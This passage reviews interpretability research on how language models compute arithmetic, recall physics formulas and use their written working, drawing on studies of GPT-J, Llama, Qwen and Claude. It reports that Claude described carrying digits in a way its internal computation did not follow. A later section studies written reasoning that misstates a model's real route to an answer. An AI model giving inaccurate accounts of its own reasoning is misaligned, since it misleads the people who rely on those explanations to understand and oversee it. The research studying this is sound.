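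In the second half of the network, the circuit worked with about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and looked for patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular digit in the result, to its remainder after division by some number, or to a property of just one of the inputs, such as being even. The combined effects of these neurons, rather than a single rule, produce the answer. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, another does so for numbers with a 5 in the tens place and a third for numbers ending in 8, then only 158 gets a higher score from all three.

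Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, although the standard was fairly loose, requiring a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and those the rule predicted. They got better evidence by switching off the neurons for one rule. Accuracy, which started at 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied and by less on other problems.

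The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where it had too few relevant rules. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Accuracy also depended heavily on the test. GPT-J answered 23% of the additions correctly in this study, compared with 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. This study used larger numbers and prompts without instructions, and it is hard to say which difference mattered more.

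The word "heuristic" also leaves part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if its inputs together already indicate the approximate result. A list of such neurons doesn't explain how the model gets even a rough answer when it subtracts 68 from 226.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude

Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer: features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which supports a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which supports a sum ending in 5.

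Together the two paths give 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate only has to be within about 5 of the true sum, so the model can get the tens digit right without carrying. People instead learn to add the units, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had reached 95, it said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its method of calculation separately during training.

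The path for the last digit contains something like a lookup table, since the model has memorised that 6 and 9 give a final 5. The model can also use this entry in text that contains no plus sign. In a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

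This matters for physics because problems rarely spell out the sums they require. In the thrown-ball example, a model has to infer that it should add 36 and 64. The *Polymer* example shows that Claude can make such a connection, but the researchers do not know how it determines when to add or which numbers to use.

### Reusing addition for months and weekdays

Llama 3.1 8B also adds when a question doesn't look like addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving halfway round. For the addition, it uses periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 addition, rather than a period of 12, which would suit months.

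Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company's own May 2026 account of this work, locates the addition in layer 18. The model finds the sum's remainder on each circle at the same time. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 on the circle with period 2, 4 on the one with period 5 and 4 on the one with period 10. These remainders fit 4 and 24 as well as 14, so the model needs circles with longer periods. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, which reports an independent reproduction, also lists circles with periods of 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 20, 14 is directly opposite both 4 and 24.

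Probes trained only on addition also worked on weekdays and months, and the same neurons responded in similar ways across tasks. To test whether the model uses the circles, the researchers shifted all of them together while it answered a question about months, and its answer changed. But they had to make the circles many times larger than they naturally are, which is why Goodfire calls its account compelling but incomplete. The experiment shows that later layers can read a sum from the circles, but it is weaker evidence of how much those layers depend on the circles in an ordinary run.

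This kind of reuse is evidence that the model hasn't memorised the answer to every question. The same mechanism could also add speeds, energies or times in physics problems, but that is still a guess because these experiments didn't include physical quantities.

### Rules or rotation?

Kantamneni and Tegmark think that models follow a definite algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only part of a more complicated mechanism. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their disagreement isn't just due to studying different models.

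The accounts disagree much less about what individual neurons do. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of GPT-J's most important neurons as a combination of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that follows the sum with a period of 10 is most active when the sum ends in a particular digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a rule about the last digit. With a period of 100, the activity has one broad peak in every hundred numbers, which looks like a rule about a range. Claude's two paths are consistent with this description, with the small circles supplying the last digit and the line or the largest circle supplying the approximate size.

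Switching off a rule's neurons should harm the matching problems on either account, so this test can't distinguish between them. It is more useful to test whether later layers use a single state representing the sum. A model that only added up independent support for different answers would not need such a state. The evidence here favours rotation, because at some layers in GPT-J, nine values calculated from the sum described the state at the last position better than 27 general-purpose directions did, judging by their effect on the answer.

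So the two accounts mostly describe one mechanism at different levels, with the rules using information taken from the circles. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' real inputs with fitted waves, they recovered only about 75% of the performance, so some rules may not involve the circles. It is also unknown whether Claude adds the same way as GPT-J. Claude's table of last digits could be a real difference, or it could come partly from the method, since sparse features might split a continuous rotation into separate pieces that look like a table.

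### Expressions with several operations

Most formulas in physics combine several operations. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how four models with roughly 10 billion parameters handle expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2). They report their main results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used Patchscopes, described earlier, to read numbers from the models' internal states.

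Up to about layer 30, the positions of the numbers in Qwen held information about the numbers themselves. Attention then moved this information to the last position, where both the intermediate result (6 − 2 = 4) and the final result (4 + 3 = 7) began to be readable from about layer 31. For some types of expression, the intermediate result faded as the final one became clearer, which suggests that later layers turned one into the other. Qwen didn't work through the expression position by position, as a person might by working out 6 − 2 at the closing bracket and then adding 3.

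To test this, Li and colleagues disrupted attention heads while the model computed expressions of the form (a − b) + (c − d). Some of these heads have the most effect on the MLP in layer 33, where the differences are readable, and others on the MLP in layer 36, where the final result is readable. The table shows how often the researchers could read each result.

| Heads disrupted | a − b | c − d | Final result |
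|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| 16 heads for layer 33 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| 32 heads for layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| 16 heads for layer 36 | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| 32 heads for layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Disrupting the heads for layer 36 destroyed the final result but left the differences intact. Disrupting those for layer 33 reduced both, and Li and colleagues conclude that the final result depends on the differences. The row for 16 heads makes this less convincing, because the final result collapsed there while the differences became only slightly less readable. These heads carry the original numbers, so disrupting them may have harmed the final result directly rather than through the differences.

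If Qwen handled the ball problem in a similar way, it would form the 400 around layer 33 of 48, leaving about 15 layers to find the square root. Longer expressions are harder. A smaller model got 45% of expressions right when they required four rounds of combining numbers, but only 15% when they required seven. Li and colleagues conclude that neither "memory" nor "reasoning" accurately describes what the models do.

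### Multiplication, division and square roots

The ball problem needs a product and a square root, and there is much less evidence on how models compute these. Claude's method for addition also wouldn't transfer easily to multiplication. The last digit is no harder to find, since 6 × 9 = 54 means that 36 × 59 must end in 4. But the product is 2,124, and to choose it over 2,114 and 2,134, the estimate must again be within about 5, which is about 5% of the sum of 95 but only 0.2% of the product.

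Multiplication also seems to work differently from addition. Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads to explain 90% of Llama 3 8B's performance on multiplication, but only 6 to explain 97% on addition. The model was 84% accurate on multiplication and 97% accurate on addition, even though the products were small enough to fit in one token. When Kantamneni and Tegmark asked GPT-J to multiply by 1.5, their helix recovered 66% of the effect of the real state, while the nine general-purpose directions recovered 85%. When multiplying, GPT-J evidently uses some information about the numbers that the helix leaves out.

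All these studies used whole-number answers for division. Nikankin and colleagues counted 11 as the right answer to 45 ÷ 4, whereas a physicist would want 11.25. Half of their division problems had the answer 0, which helps explain why Pythia scored 75% on division and only 30% on addition. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 99% on multiplication but 73% on division.

None of these studies tested square roots. For perfect squares, a model could combine rough size with the last digit, much as Claude does for sums. The square root of 729 is between 20 and 30, and because 729 ends in 9, the root must be 23 or 27. It is 27, because 25² is only 625. This method fails for 392, which isn't a perfect square. A model could instead start from the familiar √400 = 20. Since 392 is 2% smaller than 400, its square root is about 1% smaller than 20, which gives 19.8.

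An answer such as 19.8 is also difficult because many models split it into "19", a decimal point and "8", so the model has to determine that the square root is just below 20 before it generates the first token. The additions that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied had whole-number answers of at most 198, each a single token, so their results don't show how a model keeps track of a decimal over several tokens.

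### Telling a wrong law from a wrong calculation

A model can therefore recall v² = 2gh exactly as a textbook prints it and then evaluate it in a way that no textbook describes. The evidence for this is fairly direct for addition. Some steps resemble lookup, such as recalling the last digit of 6 + 9, but the model combines several partial results to get the answer. It is reasonable to expect the same for products and roots, but this has not been established.

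A wrong answer can suggest how the model made its mistake. For a 20 m fall from rest with g = 9.8 m/s², the correct speed is about 19.8 m/s. A model that answers 14 m/s has probably used the wrong formula, because leaving out the factor of 2 gives √196 = 14. A model that answers 20 m/s may have used g = 10 or remembered that a 20 m fall is usually paired with 20 m/s. An answer of 18.8 m/s looks more like an arithmetic error.

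Arithmetic errors are not always small, however. *The Shape of Addition* studies sums of several numbers and finds that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity, which noise can push across a threshold. In 17 + 28 + 34, for example, the units add up to 19, just below 20, where the carry changes from 1 to 2. A slight error in the carry could therefore turn the answer from 79 into 89. If this happened while a model was adding several energies, the result could look like a mistake in physics.

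A simple control would be to give the model both the problem about a 37 m fall and the bare expression √(2 × 9.8 × 37). If it fails on both in the same way, the arithmetic is probably at fault. If it fails only on the word problem, it more likely chose the wrong formula or matched the numbers to the wrong symbols.

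## What the written working does

Current models usually write out something like "v² = 2gh = 2 × 10 × 20 = 400, so v = 20 m/s" instead of answering the ball problem straight away. Once "v² = 2gh" is written, the model can retrieve the relation through attention in later forward passes, just as it retrieves the height from the question, instead of recalling it again from the weights.

*Do Models Read What They Write?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) explains how a model reads its own written working. When the network processes a token, each layer computes a key and a value from the vector at that position, and the software stores both in the KV cache. Later positions attend to these stored vectors, not to the printed characters. The vectors stored for "400" may therefore hold more than the number, for example that it is the square of a speed. Two runs with identical text can continue differently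 if their stored vectors differ.

Writing a result down also feeds it back into the first layer, so a value computed in a late layer becomes available to every layer in the next pass.

### Why one pass is not always enough

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this point into a formal argument. It breaks the network's computation into operations on at most two numbers and counts how many must happen one after another. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three steps, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations it can complete between one piece of readable text and the next.

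For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, and even at the model's maximum length the total is 11,662. A longer question therefore hardly increases the number of steps the model can do in sequence, whereas every token it writes starts a new pass with roughly the same allowance again.

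This limit may matter even for the ball problem, which needs only a few operations. Much of the depth goes into adding up long lists of numbers inside each layer, and a model can need many layers for what a person would count as one multiplication. In the expressions that Li and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-14B's intermediate results became readable only at about layer 31 of 48. The limit is also only an upper bound on what the model can compute, and a trained model may use far less than the full depth.

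The argument matters more for problems that have no convenient formula. To predict the paths of three bodies that attract one another, a physicist usually calculates their positions in small time steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A model that uses this method without writing anything down will run out of layers if there are enough steps. If it writes down the positions after each step, it can use all its layers for the next one.

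This reasoning rests on several assumptions. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) notes that some of the results showing tasks to be impossible without written steps depend on an unproved conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is roughly that circuits of constant depth can't solve everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can. These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show whether a particular model needs working for a particular exercise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also fix the numerical precision and limit the size of the circuit, because a table of answers to every possible input would need very little depth. A model that has memorised the pairing of 20 m with 20 m/s has a small part of such a table, so limits on depth don't imply that it must calculate the answer.

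The limit also depends on the architecture. Some newer models run the same layers several times before they produce a token, which adds depth without adding text. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested one such model, Ouro-1.4B, on school maths problems that it had to answer directly. Its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came from the second loop, which also improved the model's scores on benchmarks without arithmetic, so the extra loops may not be substituting for written steps.

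### The ball solution, token by token

The table goes through the kinematic solution and separates the parts the model could copy from the parts that must come from its weights. If the prompt already contained the formula, the second row would change.

| Text the model writes | What it can copy | What the weights must supply |
|---|---|---|
| v | Nothing | The usual symbol for the speed that the question asks for |
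| ² = 2gh | Nothing | The law, including the factor of 2 |
| = 2 | The 2 in the formula | The habit of substituting values next |
| × 10 | The 10 in the question | The match between g and 10 |
| × 20 | The 20 in the question | The match between h and the distance fallen |
| = 400 | Nothing | The product |
| so v = | The symbol v | The need for a square root |
| 20 | The digits, but they refer to the height | The square root of 400 |
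| m/s | Parts of the unit of g | The unit of speed |

Recalling the law takes up very little of this text. Once the model has written "v²", it has already ruled out v = gt, so much of the choice between formulas happens before any formula is visible. The final number equals the height, so an attention head that copied the height would produce the right answer without any square root. Using a fall of 45 m, which ends at 30 m/s, removes that possibility. The number of passes depends on the tokeniser. Qwen2.5 and Ouro give every digit its own token, so they need three passes to write "400" and must determine the 4 before they write the zeros.

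No study has traced these steps in a physics problem. The closest is *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), which used small systems of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The model copies out the equations in its working, writes "B = 5", substitutes it and gets A = 6. To find where each result came from, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal states with those from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time.

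In Qwen2.5-7B, the written "B = 5" depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in the working. Patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect. The later "5" in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5". If physics solutions work this way, the 400 comes from "2 × 10 × 20" in the working and not directly from the height in the question, and a number copied wrongly there would carry through to the answer. In some of the other model families, the question had a weak influence on the value of B.

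### What the model settles before it writes

A model could instead work out the answer while reading the question and then write working that fits it. Kudo and colleagues used linear probes to look for signs of this in nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the working began, the best probe for A was right between 18% and 26% of the time, depending on the model, and the best probe for B between 29% and 67%. Accuracy passed 90% for both values only during the working, and for B this happened around when the model wrote the value down.

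Merin warns against relying on probes for this. In school maths problems, a probe at the last token before the answer could read a digit from the question at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions. When Merin compared prompts that were identical except for that digit, a probe could usually read it, so the information was there. This warning applies less to Kudo and colleagues' problems, which all share one format, because ordinary probes do much better on such prompts. But it also applies to successful probes, since one that seems to find B = 5 before the working begins may only be reading the 2 and the 3.

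Merin therefore ran a stronger test on the same kind of problem, with the model answering directly. Merin replaced the model's entire state at all five positions between the equation for B and the token before the answer. If the model had calculated B and carried it forward, the final answer should have changed to fit the new B. It changed this way in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the original numbers. In 8% of the pairs where the two problems had different answers, the model gave the other problem's answer, so it may form a weak version of the answer early. When the model wrote out its working, Merin could not use this method to determine whether it had calculated B in advance.

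The model answered these problems correctly, yet it does not seem to have carried B forward as a separate value. So the written solution may use a different method from the one the model uses when it answers directly. The same could be true of the ball. A model might get "20 m/s" from a learned pairing when it has to answer immediately, and from v² = 2gh when it can write out its working.

Models can still work out a good deal before writing the first step. The classic evidence comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which covers school mathematics despite its title. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. Each problem describes how a set of quantities depend on one another, with the sentences in random order, and the task is to find one of those quantities. In one easy example,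 the question is how many backpacks a school has, and some of the sentences describe irrelevant rooms at another school. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

The model got 99% of new problems right, including problems with solution structures excluded from its training. It also solved problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Its solutions almost never included an unnecessary quantity. Each step opens by naming the quantity it will calculate, so the model has to identify the necessary ones before it has worked out any values. Consistent with this, probes could read the full set of necessary quantities from its internal states before it wrote anything. Some of its mistakes were also predictable at that stage.

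The behaviour is better evidence than the probes here, because a model could hardly write the shortest solution so consistently without this information. But the training solutions contained no unnecessary steps, so training strongly favoured learning to plan. Internet training data contains many solutions with detours and false starts.

Ye and colleagues found a plan for the solution, not its result, which fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that values appear later. For the ball, a model of this kind would identify the height and g as necessary and the mass as irrelevant before writing "v² = 2gh", and calculate the 400 only when it reached that step. Such planning also needs layers. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a 16-layer model solved longer problems than a 4-layer model twice its size, even though both wrote out their steps.

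For large models, causal tests of planning come mostly from poetry. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether models writing rhyming couplets choose the rhyme at the line break, before starting the second line. The researchers patched in states from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the position where patching could change the rhyme shifted at around layer 30 from the last word of the first line to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it stayed at the last word, so these models seem to look back at that word when they write the rhyme. A model solving a physics problem could likewise reread "how fast" and "from rest" as it writes the formula, without having stored a plan.

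### Which sentences change the answer

Later passes can use the written steps, but *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that they can also ignore them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual sentences matter in 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions came from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and averaged 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences by function, classing 32.7% as calculation, 15.5% as planning and 20.1% as "fact retrieval", such as stating that the area of a circle is πr². Fact retrieval also includes repeating details of the problem, so the share of recalled formulas must be lower.

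To measure the effect of a sentence, the researchers went back to the point just before it and let the model finish the solution 100 times. They kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning and compared their answers with those from runs that included the original sentence:

importance = D_KL( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

Here S is the original sentence and T is its replacement. A and A′ are the final answers with and without S, and D_KL measures how much the distributions of the two differ. If the answers don't change, the importance is zero.

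Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt scored higher on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20 bits, and its chances of a correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chances rose sharply. It got 419,430, applied a formula based on logarithms and reached the right answer, 19.

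A low score on this measure doesn't show that a recalled formula matters little. Suppose a model writes "use v² = 2gh" and the researchers remove the sentence. Some of the new solutions will set mgh equal to ½mv² instead and still arrive at 20 m/s. The original sentence then scores close to zero, even though the model may have relied on it completely in the original solution. Bogdan and colleagues recognise this limitation, which arises whenever several lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. When they instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations changed the answers most. Together, the two measures suggest that planning determines which calculation the model does, and the calculation then produces the number.

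They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.20. The model was not trained with attention blocked, which may explain part of the disagreement. A few attention heads concentrated on particular earlier sentences, and disabling them reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found a related pattern in quantitative problems. In correct solutions, attention from the answer moved forward through the working and stayed on its key points, while in incorrect ones it was spread out.

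### Editing a value in the working

A more direct test is to change a written value, such as the 400 in the ball solution, and check whether the next step changes to match. If it does, and the new answer appears nowhere in the text, the model must have calculated that answer from the edited value.

Editing a model's written working can strongly affect its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes ten problems that its models solved correctly without supplied working. When the researchers inserted working that led to a wrong answer, the models gave that answer every time. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to say whether a file was locked, and the researchers reversed every visible statement about the lock. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its score for the file's true state fell from 0.93 to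 0.17, so it mostly gave the opposite answer.

These results show that the text matters, but a model may repeat a conclusion it finds there. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports that models' performance depends more on whether a final answer is visible than on the reasoning steps. Editing the 400 is therefore more informative than editing the last line. Models could also detect an edit and correct it, although *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models detect changes with very modest accuracy.

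Shih and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle with eight states, each made up of one of four grid cells and a bit that is 0 or 1. Every move changes the cell, and whether it also flips the bit depends on the current cell, so the order of the moves matters. One copy learned to write the state after every move, and the other learned to give only the final state. The researchers then changed the model's internal representation of the bit at a written state, without changing the printed bit.

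If the model computes from that representation, its next bit should be the one the rules give for the edited state. In the model trained to write states, this happened in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. The prediction also changed when the researchers kept the edit but changed the move, so the model was applying the rule and not just favouring one answer. The edit had little effect on the model trained only on final states or on the original model, which wasn't trained on the puzzle. Writing a state down therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will compute from it, and training can affect whether it does.

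Ordinary language models learn from many worked solutions in which each line follows from the one before, and this may teach them to use written values in a similar way. The puzzle experiment can't confirm that, but it would be simple to adapt to physics. A researcher could replace the written formula with v² = 8gh and let the model continue. The model should get v² = 1,600 and answer 40 m/s if it uses the written formula, or answer 20 m/s if it recalls the law again from its weights. Changing the internal representation of the "2" in the same way, while the text still showed v² = 2gh, would test whether the model computes from its own written formula.

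### When the working does not match the route

Sometimes the working gives a false account of how the model reached its answer, as when Claude claimed to have carried the 1 in 36 + 59. This may be common. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried to prevent it by penalising unfaithful reasoning, but the working often still had no causal effect on the answer, even when the working was long and looked purposeful.

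Kudo and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Kyle Cox that seems to contradict their own. In tasks such as judging whether a statement about sport is plausible, Cox could predict the model's final answer from its internal state at the end of the question, before it had written any reasoning. They reply that a model can answer such questions from general knowledge and doesn't need the reasoning steps. Cox's logical deduction task does require them, and there Cox had trouble predicting the answer, as Kudo and colleagues did in their arithmetic problems.

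The depth argument supports this reply. When a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model can't have finished it before writing, so the answer must depend on something in the text. The working for a 20 m fall therefore deserves less trust than the working for three attracting bodies, because a model can easily get the first answer without it. Parts of a long solution may still be unnecessary. For example, a model may need to write down a position after each time step but also add an explanation of its method that had no influence on the result.

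Even a necessary step reveals only part of the calculation. When a model writes "2 × 10 × 20 = 400", it may then use the 400 to find the speed, but the text doesn't show how it multiplied the three numbers. That multiplication happens inside the network, after the model writes the equals sign and before it writes the 4.

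## Whether recalling a law and applying it are separate abilities

Once a formula is in the text, a model can copy it instead of recalling it from its weights. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's knowledge of laws is separate from its ability to apply them, somewhat as a database's records are separate from the program that uses them. A model might fail to recall v² = 2gh but use it correctly when it is supplied, or it might recall the formula and still be unable to use it.

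Two abilities can be separable in this way even if they use the same parts of the network. So besides supplying models with missing knowledge, researchers have looked for layers that specialise in recall or in reasoning.

### What a supplied formula can reveal

If a model gets the ball problem wrong, a researcher can do more and more of the work for it and see when its answer becomes right.

| What the prompt adds | What the model still has to do |
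|---|---|
| Nothing | Recall the law, choose it over others, match the numbers to the symbols, calculate |
| A sheet of ten formulas, including v² = 2gh | Choose, match, calculate |
| v² = 2gh alone | Match, calculate |
| √(2 × 10 × 20) | Calculate |

If the model answers correctly when given the formula sheet, it likely failed to recall the formula before. It may never have stored the formula, or it may have stored it but not retrieved it. Asking it separately for the relation between speed and height fallen would help distinguish the two. If the model still answers incorrectly with the sheet but correctly with the single formula, it probably had trouble choosing the right one. If it fails even with the single formula, the error is probably in matching the problem to the formula or in the arithmetic.

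A formula on its own can also act as a hint. The formula v² = 2gh shows that the solution doesn't need the mass or the time, and that it takes one product and one square root. A model that could recall the formula but hadn't recognised that it applied here would therefore improve just as much as one that had never learned it. The sheet is a much weaker hint because it also lists v = gt and ½mv². None of the studies below uses all four versions, so each leaves some of these explanations open.

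### Supplying the facts

The most careful experiment of this kind covers science in general. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 extract the facts used in one model's written reasoning, then placed those facts before the question in another model's prompt. Each fact had to be a general statement that made sense without the question, such as a definition or a mechanism. They shuffled the facts and repeated the test five times, in case their order mattered.

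They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with copies they trained further on R1's worked solutions. For one copy of each model, this extra training covered only mathematics, so it added reasoning practice but little science. The table gives scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, about 40% of which are physics. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Without R1's facts | With R1's facts |
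|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained on maths solutions | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on maths solutions | 36.2% | 53.8% |

The facts helped the original models more than the extra training did. Facts taken from a model's own working made almost no difference, which suggests the benefit came from what R1 knew and not from having a list of facts in the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving the relevant knowledge from the weights is a major bottleneck.

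The table also contains evidence that applying knowledge is a separate ability. With the same facts in the prompt, the copies trained on maths still scored 6 to 10 points higher than the originals. Some of that difference could also come from recall, since the trained copies may have produced facts that weren't on R1's list.

To test whether the original models lacked the facts or failed to bring them up, the researchers extracted facts from the working of the maths-trained copies and turned them into quiz questions. On the questions drawn from GPQA, the original Qwen answered 72% correctly and its maths-trained copy 73%. The two Llama models scored 71% and 69%. So the training had hardly changed which of these facts the models stored. Yet the original Qwen scored 63.7% on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, when it was given facts from its trained copy, compared with 59.0% when it was given facts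 from its own working. The trained copy had apparently become better at bringing up useful facts that both models stored.

This is good evidence that a model can store a fact and not recall it when a problem requires it. However, the original Qwen got 28% of the GPQA quiz questions wrong, and the facts that made the difference could be among those it missed. Recognising a fact in a list of options is also easier than producing it. Both versions of the model wrote out their working, so the experiment shows how training on long solutions affects recall, but gives only indirect evidence about the effect of writing out the working.

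A bigger worry is that the facts may hint at the answer. The researchers inspected the facts from 300 pieces of working and found none that gave away an answer, but one of their published examples comes close. The question asks which of four structures is not involved in a gene therapy, and R1's list includes statements that two of them play no direct part in the relevant process. Those are general biological facts, but they narrow the options to two.

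To test whether the facts were hinting at the solution, Li and colleagues mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen kept 5.9 points of a gain of almost 10, and Llama kept 10.4 of almost 13. The researchers take this as evidence that the facts work as knowledge and not as clues to a particular solution. The original facts were still in the prompt, and a model could pick them out by topic, so the control is weaker than it looks. Still, the mixed set is closer to a formula sheet than to a single formula, and both models kept most of their gains with it.

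### Supplying formulas

Physics-specific experiments are older or use smaller models. In *Physics Reasoner*, Pang, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 1,124 formulas from three university textbooks and reduced them to 122, each with a description and definitions of its variables. The model first writes the known quantities in Python. It then picks a field of physics, selects formulas from that field and completes the program, which a computer runs. At two points, the model revises its work using a checklist, for example to convert units or to avoid confusing vectors with scalars.

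On three sets of university problems, the system beat the best alternative by an average of 7.6 percentage points with GPT-3.5, 3.9 with Llama 3 70B and 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo. These models are long out of date, but the breakdown of the gain is still useful. On the general physics set, GPT-3.5 scored 28.8% by writing programs without any help. Adding the formulas raised this to 30.1%, or one more problem out of 73. Also adding the checklists raised it to 38.4%, or another six problems.

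So a complete set of relevant formulas helped very little until the model also had instructions for using them. Revision alone doesn't explain the rest of the gain, because GPT-3.5 scored only 30.1% when it criticised and revised its programs without the checklists. However, the checklists covered more than application. They include a check that the formulas are appropriate, and the field-specific versions add warnings about common confusions, such as mixing up two constants in electrostatics.

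GPT-3.5 was asked for the electric field 12 cm from the centre of two concentric spherical shells, with radii of 10 and 15 cm and charges of 4 and 2 coulombs. It used the right formula, E = kQ/r², but substituted the outer shell's charge, although only the inner shell contributes to the field at that point. Knowing the formula isn't enough to solve this problem, because which charge Q stands for depends on the situation.

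In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) cut a sheet of formulas and constants into 500-character segments. For each problem, a search program finds the three most similar segments and inserts them into the prompt unchanged. This resembles a database lookup much more closely than anything inside a transformer does. The records sit outside the model, and anyone could correct one without changing the rest.

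The researchers used this as a baseline for their own training method. They tested four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters on five physics benchmarks, and the sheet raised accuracy in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 8.6 points. On PhysicsQA, one of the two hardest sets, human judges also classified the mistakes. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers with a conceptual error, meaning the model used the wrong law or used a law where it doesn't hold. These answers could also contain other errors.

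| Model | Accuracy without sheet | Accuracy with sheet | Conceptual errors without sheet | Conceptual errors with sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 28.6% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30.6% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 61.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 31.2% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 33.4% | 41.6% | 50.8% | 57.9% |

Even with the formulas available, about half or more of the wrong answers contained a conceptual error. For Qwen, the share of wrong answers with a conceptual error rose steeply while the number of wrong answers fell only slightly, so it probably made more conceptual errors with the formula sheet than without it. A small model may well use a formula because it is in the prompt rather than because it fits the problem.

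The search could explain some of the errors. A problem about a diver may share few words with the segment that contains v² = 2gh, and if the search returns the wrong segments, the model doesn't get the formula. Choosing a law from a described situation is hard for the search program for the same reason that it is hard for the model. But conceptual errors also persisted after training, even though the training method responded to them with formulas from the same sheet and an explanation of the mistake. More than 42% of each model's wrong answers still had a conceptual error. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that supplying the correct principle doesn't guarantee its correct application.

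The two physics studies therefore put more weight on application than Li and colleagues do, possibly because they test different material. Graduate-level science questions often depend on an obscure fact, and a model that is given the fact has little left to work out. School and university physics problems reuse a small number of laws, so recall is less often the obstacle, and more of the problem lies in choosing the law and identifying its quantities.

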